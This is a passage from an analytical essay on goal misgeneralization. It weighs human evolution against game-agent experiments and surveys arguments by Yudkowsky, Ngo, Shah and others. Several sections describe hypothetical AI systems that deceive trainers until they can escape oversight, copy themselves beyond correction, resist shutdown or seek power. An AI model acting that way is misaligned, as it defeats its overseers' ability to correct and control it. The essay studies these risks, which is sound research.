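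The experiments support the respondent's weaker version. CoinRun agents mostly learned to seek the coin when it was placed randomly in a few percent of their training levels, so training on a reward can make an agent pursue what the reward was for, though it doesn't guarantee this.

### Mechanism

We know roughly what people want, and we can explain afterwards why each of those wants would have been a useful guide to reproduction. These explanations are plausible, but we can't test them by rerunning human prehistory with a different food supply, and there is no second human lineage to check them against.

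With game agents, researchers can change one feature of the training and keep the rest the same. They have varied how often the coin moves, how far from its corner the cheese is placed, and how many levels penalize the proxy, and the learned goal changed in response. These experiments show that the range of training situations affects which goal a network learns, which evidence from human evolution can only suggest.

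The experiments are less informative about why a network learns one proxy rather than another. In the 2021 draft, Langosco and colleagues sorted their results into three kinds. The coin agent and the cheese agent learned a simple pattern of movement instead of pursuing a visible object. The agent in the color-and-shape maze, which in that version trained on a yellow gem and then met a yellow star and a red gem, had to choose between two visual features that had always appeared together. The agent that hoarded keys had learned to value a step on the way to the reward. Food and love, the human proxies in the ICML paper, are steps on the way to descendants, so only the keys experiment closely resembles the evolution story. CoinRun, the most famous of the four games, supports the mechanism claim, but its agent's substitution of a movement pattern for an object has no obvious counterpart in human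 history.

Langosco and colleagues also didn't test density by itself. They suggest that the agent may have come to value keys because it encountered them more often than rewards, but they didn't train a comparison agent with keys as rare as rewards. The case for simplicity is stronger in CoinRun, where moving right is a simple behavior, and weaker in the mazes, where later work traced an apparent preference for color partly to how the network receives its image.

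The training levels in CoinRun and the mazes were consistent with more than one goal, so Langosco and colleagues regard goal misgeneralization there as unavoidable unless the learner's inductive biases happen to match what the designers intended. This reasoning holds for any learner, including one shaped by natural selection, but it can be applied only after someone has identified the competing goals. Neither evolution nor the experiments show a developer how to list the proxies in a large, realistic training set or predict which one a network will adopt.

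### Frequency

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that examples built to fail give little information about how likely the failure is. Adjusting an environment until an agent misbehaves shows that the failure can occur there. Estimating a rate would require counting how many ordinary training runs produce the failure, which nobody has done.

Their unsuccessful attempts don't fill the gap, since the team was looking for failures in those cases too. In the comments on *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the forum post that accompanied the DeepMind paper, a reader concluded from the team's account that competent pursuit of a wrong goal can happen in odd circumstances but is not the default. A member of the team agreed about present systems but not about future ones, which would be more general and more competent. This forecast rested on an argument about the effect of greater competence,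 since a system must be competent in unfamiliar situations before it can competently pursue the wrong goal there.

Evolution offers a single case. If we generously treat humans as a fair sample of what optimization processes produce, and start out considering every failure rate equally plausible, one failure would raise our average estimate to two thirds. The middle 90 percent of the range would still run from about 22 to 97 percent. Most critics would also reject the assumption that humans are a fair sample.

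Ben Garfinkel, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, doubted that humans caring about things other than their genes in itself adds any reason for concern, though people usually find it alarming. If selection had instead produced people who cared only about preserving their genes, he argued, one might expect machine learning to produce systems that cared only about preserving their own parameters, and such systems would have obvious reasons to behave badly. If that outcome would have been more worrying, the actual one should not add to the worry. Garfinkel still saw reason to worry in our evolutionary history, because what humans ended up caring about looks partly random and hard to predict. He said that his narrower argument felt a little sophistic and that he wasn't sure he endorsed it.

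Its logic is sound, though. Let D be the claim that trained systems will generalize dangerously, and E the observation that humans care about more than their genes. The probability of D before looking must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible observation:

$$P(D)=P(D\mid E)\,P(E)+P(D\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

Suppose someone starts with a 30 percent probability for D and sees a 20 percent chance of finding that humans care only about their genes. If that finding would raise their probability for D to 50 percent, then finding that humans don't care only about their genes must lower it to 25 percent.

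The comparison between genes and parameters is the doubtful step. In natural selection, success means copying genes, and genes are also what carry over to the next round. In machine learning, reward measures success but the parameters carry over. If we match fitness with reward, which is the natural reading of the 2022 definitions, the counterpart of a person who wants only fitness is a CoinRun agent that wants only coins, which is what its designers wanted. On that reading, finding that humans pursue fitness would have been good news, and finding that they don't is mildly bad news.

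A commenter replied to Garfinkel with an argument that doesn't rely on the comparison with evolution. Selection and gradient descent only require certain behavior in certain situations, the commenter argued, and many goals would produce that behavior. A system that learns to answer truthfully when its trainers know the answer might be truthful in general, or it might tell the truth only when they could catch it lying. For anyone who thinks in these terms, the commenter wrote, "the evolution example doesn't really matter any more". The example could still be used, in the commenter's view, to argue against someone who believes that the simplest goal will be the intended one, and it suits audiences who already think of training as optimizing for a goal. But the commenter thought it was hardly evidence of anything once someone had accepted the abstract argument, and disagreed with people who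 infer from it that misalignment is probable.

If that is right, evolution and the coin agent both illustrate the argument for this claim, but the argument doesn't depend on either. The coin agent is the better illustration, because the two goals that fit its training are easy to see. The commenter used CoinRun to make the point, asking what the difference would be between training an agent to get the coin and training it to reach the end of the level.

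Garfinkel thought human history might be more instructive if people looked at particular motives. On high-end estimates, he wrote, our average ancestor may have killed about a quarter of a person, and killing was often punished. Most people now have a strong aversion to murder and will give up a lot to avoid it. The aversion varies from person to person, gives way under strong enough incentives, and weakens as the method becomes less like those our ancestors had, so killing with a drone strike is easier than killing with a rock. He graded this evidence "B-", or moderately reassuring for anyone hoping to train AI systems that don't kill. The commenter found it only slightly reassuring, because AI systems will train in situations very unlike those of our ancestors. He proposed studying language models instead, because researchers understand a model's "ancestral environment" much better than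 ours and can give the model a new one through further training.

### Severity

The harm in the experiments was trivial. Agents missed coins, hoarded keys or cut down virtual trees. One reader of the DeepMind examples considered them failures of capability and said they did not make the idea of rebellious AI more convincing.

Shah and colleagues therefore connect their examples to catastrophe by argument. They ask readers to imagine two advanced systems that the same training could produce. The intended model does what its designers want. The deceptive model has a different goal, but it knows that its designers would penalize it for showing this, so it behaves as they wish for as long as they can correct it. Because the two behave alike in training, even feedback that is always correct cannot distinguish them. If training happens to produce the deceptive model, it will try to escape oversight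 once it can.

This problem has the same structure as the CoinRun one, but the two possibilities are harder to tell apart. The coin agent's designers could have separated the two goals by moving the coin. To separate the intended model from the deceptive one, designers would have to make the system believe it could misbehave without being caught, and a deceptive model would be watching for such tests. The argument establishes that the deceptive model is possible. It assumes, without evidence from the experiments, that such a model could arise, and it doesn't address whether the learner's inductive bias favors it.

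The DeepMind paper uses two hypothetical stories to illustrate what goal misgeneralization might lead to. In one, a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurant meetings before the Covid-19 pandemic keeps pressing for them when its user would rather talk by video. In the other, a superhuman AI programmer that has the goal of getting people to accept its code turns to manipulation and hacking. The forum post adds that continued training might not help, because a system with a wrong goal could copy itself to a server where gradient descent no longer reaches it.

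Advocates of the evolution example have more support here, because humans did become powerful. Whether the outcome was a disaster depends on the measure. The pessimistic forecast in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* rests on how little weight people give to fitness. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts gene copies, the measure of evolutionary success, and only extinction scores zero on that count. By that measure, the divergence between what humans want and what increases their fitness has so far done little harm.

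Both readings seem fair, but they concern different questions. The gene count describes what has happened so far. The other reading is about what a very capable agent would do with something it values only a little, and nobody has yet observed that in humans, who are still gaining power. Yudkowsky emphasizes this timing. He estimates that farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and says that people kept reproducing much as before until contraception and many other technologies appeared later, in a burst that was very fast by the standards of natural selection. He expects that a sharp gain in an AI system's abilities could likewise break many safety assumptions at once.

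He also uses humans to argue that capabilities generalize further than alignment does. In his account, a false belief gets corrected because it leads to bad predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that happens to fit the training cases, which is why humans could reach the Moon without caring much about fitness. The coin agent fits this pattern, since it kept its skill at dodging hazards but pursued the wrong goal. But the same agent lost its skill when Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the image, so capabilities do not always generalize further, even in one game.

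The items about correlated failures and about capabilities generalizing further than alignment were among the most controversial in the survey of DeepMind's team, as was Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence has a simple core while alignment has none. One respondent suggested that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core for alignment, and another was hopeful because humans do manage to extend their values to new situations. The team thus agreed with Yudkowsky when he used the human case to support something close to the existence claim, but was divided when he used it to support more. The survey's organizers also cautioned that people often agreed with a statement while disagreeing about how much danger it implied, so the agreement on item 16 doesn't show that respondents agreed about severity.

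### Natural selection and gradient descent

Evolution supports the claims about frequency and severity only if it is a fair guide to machine training. The usual objection starts with a difference that the 2021 draft conceded. Selection, unlike gradient descent, does not calculate its adjustments.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, makes a more basic objection in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Selection adjusts genomes, and a genome builds a brain that then learns on its own. The genome can influence what the brain finds rewarding, but it doesn't otherwise control what a person encounters or concludes. Nobody corrects a reward that went to the wrong behavior or supplies an experience the person missed. The next generation just starts with slightly different brains. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network that will act, and the developers choose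 both its data and its rewards.

Pope applies this to Yudkowsky's example of ice cream. Our ancestors had none, so selection could not have penalized a taste for it, but developers who see a model doing something they dislike can penalize that behavior directly. Human values also appear throughout the text that current models train on, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at.

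Our ancestors may have known nothing of genes, but they knew what grandchildren were, and wanting many grandchildren matches fitness much more closely than wanting food or status does. Selection could have favored people who planned their whole lives around grandchildren, but on the whole it didn't. So having the right concept is not enough to make it the goal. Singh and colleagues' worm-eating agents suggest one reason, since a person trying to plan for grandchildren on the savanna would also have had a poor model of the world.

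Other defenders of the example accept Pope's description but change the comparison. They compare evolution to the whole field of machine-learning research, which tries out training methods and keeps what works, and a human lifetime to one training run. This leaves two gaps to worry about, between what a person values and what the brain rewards, and between what the person values and fitness. An AI system's values could similarly differ from what its training score rewards and from what its designers intend. The critics answer that designers, unlike evolution, are trying to close the second gap, and that they get feedback much sooner. One defender put the delay in feedback at about 50 years for grandchildren and five months for a large training run, a factor of roughly a hundred, and thought that the speed of AI systems might make up much of that difference. A critic replied that selection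 takes thousands of years to establish a noticeable trait, which makes the difference many times larger.

Looking at the brain's own rewards can also support the opposite lesson, that a gap between a training signal and the resulting goal is not in itself cause for alarm. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* draws on shard theory, which explains values as the product of many reinforced habits of thought. In this account, human values fail to match the brain's reward system, and that mismatch is the only process known to have produced values that people would want an AI system to share.

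Yudkowsky had expected objections of this sort. He wrote that people would find reasons why the human case doesn't carry over to gradient descent, such as the limited information that can pass through the genome, and that they would be ignoring the only warning from a case of general intelligence. His argument is about how much weight to give the human case, and it doesn't rebut the differences. A commenter on Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* took a milder position, conceding most of the biology but still finding natural selection a reasonable analogy for a trained system that ends up with the wrong goal.

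### Do the experiments escape the objection?

The part of Pope's objection about gradient descent doesn't apply to the experiments, because gradient descent trained every agent. Pope's point about control does apply, because the CoinRun designers chose the levels and could largely prevent the failure by changing a few of them. How encouraging this is depends on whether developers know which proxy to look for.

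One DeepMind respondent asked why anyone would rely on generalization to dangerous situations when developers could train for the behavior they want there. Yudkowsky answers in item 10 of his list that nobody can let a system try something lethal, observe the result and then correct it. Moving a coin in an experiment is harmless, but a real opportunity to take control of a data center can't go into the training set, and an imitation of one may differ in ways that a capable system would notice.

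The experiments also face an objection about scale. Garfinkel listed video-game agents among the weak evidence on AI risk because they will probably be very different from future systems. In the same sentence, he called human evolution a single data point with many important differences from the AI case. He contrasted both with climate change, for which researchers have a historical record and tested models. He concluded that with evidence this poor, it would be hard to become confident that the risk was small, even if it was.

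Yudkowsky's version of the scale objection is harder to answer with more experiments. He expects some problems to appear only once a system can deceive or replace its operators, and fixes that work in toy settings to fail in a much more intelligent system. Several of DeepMind's respondents disagreed about the implications. One accepted that some problems would first arise naturally at higher levels of intelligence, but said that researchers could look for examples in weaker systems, citing goal misgeneralization as one. Another said that researchers could still usefully study problems in safe settings even if those problems first occur in dangerous ones.

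Later work on language models partly supports this. Researchers have reproduced the CoinRun failure in models with billions of parameters and found that some larger models resist it, which nobody could have learned from a game agent or from human history. Each such study slightly narrows the difference in scale, but human evolution will always be a single case. The studies cannot yet test a system with a real chance of escaping correction, which is the kind of system that the most worrying version of the severity claim concerns. One of DeepMind's eight respondents expected that many alignment problems would appear before such a system exists and that many would not.

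## Have later authors cited the experiments in place of evolution?

Later authors have cited the experiments in place of evolution mainly to show that goal misgeneralization happens. When they argue about how common or harmful it will be, some still cite human evolution, and others make arguments that depend on neither example.

Six texts by four lead authors and speakers show a range of views. Two are Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and Garfinkel's remarks on the Effective Altruism Forum, both discussed above. Two more are versions of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), which Ngo first wrote alone while working at OpenAI and later revised with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. The last two are podcast interviews with Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours: *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023) and *What it's really like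 to run AGI safety at Google DeepMind* (2026). This is a hand-picked sample of people who know the subject well and disagree about it, so it can't show how often other authors used either example.

| Text | Use of human evolution | Use of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin* | Existence, frequency and severity | None in his argument about learned goals |
| Garfinkel's remarks | Weak evidence about AI risk | Weak evidence about AI risk |
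| Ngo, first version | Severity, because goals can grow in scope | A citation for the name of the problem |
| Ngo, latest version | Mechanism and severity | Existence and mechanism |
| Shah's 2023 interview | Existence, but not frequency | None in his main argument |
| Shah's 2026 interview | None in his case about likelihood | None in his case about likelihood |

### How Ngo's paper changed

According to 80,000 Hours, Ngo spent a year on a PhD about the analogy between the development of AI and the evolution of human intelligence, then left in 2021 to join OpenAI. But the main argument in the first version of his paper, dated August 2022, leaves out the usual point that evolution selected for fitness and people want other things.

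Ngo imagines one network developing into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental tasks. At first it learns goals that correlate with reward. Later it understands its training well enough to behave well for strategic reasons. Finally it becomes too capable for people to supervise, and its behavior on new tasks depends on how its earlier goals carry over. He cites Langosco and colleagues for the name of this last problem but describes none of their agents. He could not have cited the DeepMind paper, which appeared two months later.

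His explanation of where the wrong goals come from goes beyond CoinRun. He expects goals to carry over best if training rewarded them in many different environments. Designers reward some of these on purpose, such as obedience. Others reflect the weaknesses of human raters, who may reward answers that merely sound right. He gives curiosity and making money as examples of a third group, which are useful almost everywhere.

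Moving the coin in a few training levels was an easy remedy for CoinRun, but it doesn't work for useful goals like these. Making money is much harder to separate from doing well, because money helps with many tasks. The same was true of food for our ancestors and of keys in the keys-and-chests game. The agent that hoarded keys therefore illustrates Ngo's argument better than the coin agent does, and it is the one that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann use in the latest version.

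Their other illustration is InstructGPT. In the first version, Ngo offered it as an early sign that training can instill the goals designers want, since it followed instructions much more consistently than GPT-3. The latest version uses it as an example of goal misgeneralization, as the DeepMind team had suggested. Both descriptions can be true, because a model can be too ready to follow instructions, but even the DeepMind team doubted that InstructGPT was a clear case of misgeneralization.

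The revision also uses DeepMind's tree-chopping agent to show that continued training can correct a behavior too late, which the human example shows less well. Much of the paper's argument assumes that a system meets new situations after training has stopped, and a critic could answer that developers might keep training it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann reply that the world never stops changing, that a system still in training also changes the situations it encounters, and that the key question is whether further training corrects the behavior before it has done unacceptable harm or become hard to correct. The tree agent cut down all its trees before it learned to leave some standing. The point about timing holds even if the agent did not really have a wrong goal.

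In 2022 Ngo wrote that AGIs "will likely use their intelligence to pursue goals" very undesirable to humans. The latest version, which has two sets of experiments to cite, is more cautious. It concludes that systems trained with currently popular techniques "may" learn such goals, and its authors warn that many of their concepts remain abstract and informal. It also lists goal misgeneralization as a research problem that has been studied even less than faulty rewards. Its suggested remedies include searching for inputs that provoke bad behavior, so that training can penalize it, and inspecting the concepts inside a network. The 2022 papers provide a starting point for this laboratory work, which human prehistory cannot do.

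### Where Ngo still relies on evolution

The latest version mentions human evolution alongside the experiments in its claim about the mechanism, which involves spurious correlations between reward and other features (proxies). The experiments show that a network can adopt such a feature as a goal, and the human example shows that the same can happen over a long history in a complicated world.

Ngo also uses evolution to support an idea that none of the 2022 experiments tested, that goals grow in scope. He expects capable systems to learn general concepts and to reason about how to achieve goals stated in those terms. A goal such as "understand the world" has no natural stopping point, so a system could pursue it with more resources and for longer than it did in training. He sees little reason to expect a bounded version, such as understanding the world a certain amount and then stopping.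 His precedent is humans, who evolved to pursue goals concerning small groups in small territories and now pursue some of those goals on a global scale.

His argument for severity depends on this step. Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a system with large goals has a reason to gain power and to prevent people from shutting it down. A system whose only goal is to reach the right-hand wall has little reason to do either.

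Ngo's answer to the objection that good goals should also grow in scope does not depend on evolution or on the games. Ngo argues that a more capable system will find more ways around constraints such as obedience, much as an adult can persuade a child to approve of something harmful. A system that pursues a positive aim such as human wellbeing, but without obedience, would have no reason to let people correct its idea of wellbeing, so its designers would have to get that idea right in advance.

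Some people care about strangers on other continents, though many care much more about their families and neighbors. This human precedent shows that a learner's goals can extend beyond the setting that produced them, but not that they usually do, or that the broader goals replace the narrower ones.

The revision adds two other arguments for broad goals. One concerns feedback between a system and its surroundings, such as a self-fulfilling prediction. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann cite, among other cases, an artificial evolution experiment in which an algorithm designed an oscillator that used radio signals from nearby computers. The other argument, from Yudkowsky, is that an agent already 99 percent sure it has achieved its goal can still gain by becoming 99.9 percent sure, which might justify ever larger plans.

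Later experiments have tested one of the ideas that Ngo illustrated with evolution. In a footnote to the first version, he suggested that goals learned early in training might remain strong later, as curiosity, sexual desire and territoriality have persisted from our animal ancestors. Brown and Young found that their retrained agents were still drawn to their old targets. This is better evidence for Ngo's suggestion than the human comparison, because the researchers could change the order of training and watch the preferences change.

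### What Shah thought the analogy could do

In 2023 Shah told 80,000 Hours that people who learn about AI safety online often treat analogies as strong evidence, most commonly the evolution analogy. He did not object to the modest argument that evolution produced general intelligence, so gradient descent might too. He objected to people who go on to say that humans don't pursue fitness and conclude that disaster is nearly certain.

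He accepted that the human case points to a problem that can arise, and gave goal misgeneralization as one of its names. He said the case was enough "to raise the hypothesis into consideration". Finding out how likely the problem is requires looking at the details of how AI systems learn. His team had been similarly cautious about its own experiments.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested one such detail. Mice that didn't try to avoid dying left fewer offspring, so animals evolved a drive for self-preservation, but nothing similar selects for AI systems that resist being turned off. Shah agreed that this was a difference and shared Wiblin's caution about taking comfort from it, because a system pursuing some goal could work out that staying on would help.

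Shah still found the evolution analogy useful for generating ideas. He told 80,000 Hours that he looked for the mechanism behind an idea in the original domain, then checked whether the same mechanism operates in AI. He also thought analogies helped explain a belief to others, though he considered the electricity analogy easier to get across.

### An argument that needs neither example

When Wiblin asked for a conceptual argument strong enough to change someone's mind, Shah gave one based on how training uses reward. It explains why a correct reward rule does not determine what a network will pursue.

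In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the change to a network's adjustable numbers θ after one episode is

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}r_k\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, $s_t$ is what the agent saw at step t, $a_t$ is the move it made, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gave that move. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change that would make the move more likely. The inner sum adds up the rewards r from that step onwards, so the adjustment is larger for moves followed by a lot of reward.

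The reward rule affects this formula only through the rewards the agent received. Suppose one rule gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and another gives 10 for reaching the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, both rules give the same reward at the same step, so every adjustment is identical. Two training runs that start from the same network and make the same random choices would then produce the same network, even if they used different rules.

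The network therefore can't reflect the difference between the two rules. Shah argued that even someone sure that the model will optimize one of the rules consistent with its training needs a further argument to say which. Pessimists need that argument as much as optimists do, since there is no reason yet to expect the bad goal either.

The argument also covers fewer cases than the experiments do. It is exact only when the rules agree on everything the agent meets in training, and they did not always agree in the cheese mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built. Nobody could have used the formula above to calculate how many revealing levels those agents needed.

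Shah told 80,000 Hours that machine-learning researchers often find such an argument intriguing, see no flaw in it and go back to what they were doing. He thought they had learned to respond this way because theories about neural networks have a poor record of predicting experiments. The coin agent was made for these researchers. But about half a year after his own paper appeared, Shah was still imagining a stronger demonstration, in which an AI system disempowers stand-ins for people in a simulated world. He didn't think anyone had achieved it. He evidently didn't think the examples with shields, trees and flight bookings had settled the claim about severity.

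### People as evidence on the other side

Humans also gave Shah a reason for hope. He told 80,000 Hours that humans are intelligent and have goals but are not very good at seeking power and resources, which the severity claim usually assumes a capable agent will do. His favorite example came from the writer Scott Alexander, who had tried and failed to persuade fellow medical students to guess when they didn't know an answer in an important exam. As Shah remembered it, wrong answers lost points, but guessing still raised the expected score.

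Having goals leads few people to conclude that they should try to take over the world. Shah thought anyone very confident of disaster should expect nearly all humans to be optimizing for power and resources.

This uses the outcome of human evolution in the opposite way from Ngo, who saw ambitions on a global scale in the goals people ended up with. Each description is true of some people. The disagreement is partly about which people resemble a future AI system, and we can't settle that by looking at a single species.

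Shah said that his argument, which he first wrote down in under an hour to answer someone's question, shouldn't move people much. He granted that most people couldn't take over the world if they tried, so it is reasonable for them not to plan for it. He was also less confident about a system far beyond human ability, which might have to be more consistently rational. He was more hopeful about the systems that would come before it, which might help researchers align their successors. In 2023 he thought that people could defend any probability between 1 and 50 percent that misalignment would make things go badly.

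### Shah's case in 2026

According to Wiblin, he and Shah recorded their second conversation on December 4, 2025, and 80,000 Hours released it in June 2026. Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said he was speaking only for himself. He knew of no "particularly compelling argument" that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He thought many arguments made it plausible, which was enough to justify his own career, but that each had large holes as an argument that it was likely.

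Shah explained this without mentioning evolution or his own paper. When Wiblin described Yudkowsky's case as focused on misgeneralization, Shah said he would not have put it that way. He declined to argue with Yudkowsky's whole worldview in one podcast. He accepted the case as a reason to think misaligned goals plausible, but did not see how Yudkowsky got from there to "extremely likely". In 2023 he had used the human example to make the same distinction between plausible and extremely likely.

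Shah's most specific objection was about the length of training tasks. He agreed that developers might accidentally reward deception, and that this was perhaps even likely. But he expected them to train systems on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so the natural prediction was a system that gets as much reward as it can within that time. Taking over the world would make sense only for a system with much longer-term goals. Such goals might develop from training on short tasks, but he didn't think people should expect it by default.

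Ngo, Chan and Mindermann had addressed this possibility in a note, using humans as an example. They wrote that humans "train" for a lifetime of decades but sometimes pursue goals over centuries or millennia by handing tasks on to new generations. An AI system that runs for a limited time might similarly launch copies of itself that share a long-term goal.

How well the comparison works depends on what counts as training. If training is a single lifetime, a plan lasting centuries goes far beyond it. If training is natural selection, caring about one's great-grandchildren is roughly what it favored, so this is not a case of a goal outgrowing its training. Endowing a university to last for centuries is a better example, but most people don't do that. Here too, the human case makes Ngo's scenario plausible but doesn't show that it is the default.

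The closest experiment is Monster Gridworld, in which agents trained on short episodes kept collecting useless shields in longer ones. This is not evidence that the agents had acquired longer-term plans. Testing Shah's prediction would require systems that can plan, and training that varies the length of the task.

Shah was equally unimpressed by evidence from current AI systems. He told 80,000 Hours that most reported cases of models scheming looked to him like role-play of an incompetent science-fiction villain, or like behavior that an aligned system might also show. The good behavior of current models did not reassure him much either, because he had always worried about systems whose reasoning people could not follow, and those didn't exist yet.

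He also expected the tendency to misbehave to vary considerably between models, because small changes late in training can have large effects on it. Game agents whose training differed only in the random seed came to prefer different objects, which fits this view. If he is right, there is no single frequency of misbehavior that evidence from a species or a game agent could establish, and developers will have to test each model. Shah preferred a similar approach to the larger dispute, in which researchers would work out whether each next step in scaling up AI was safe. At the time of the interview he thought the next step was safe, but he allowed that at some point one might not be.
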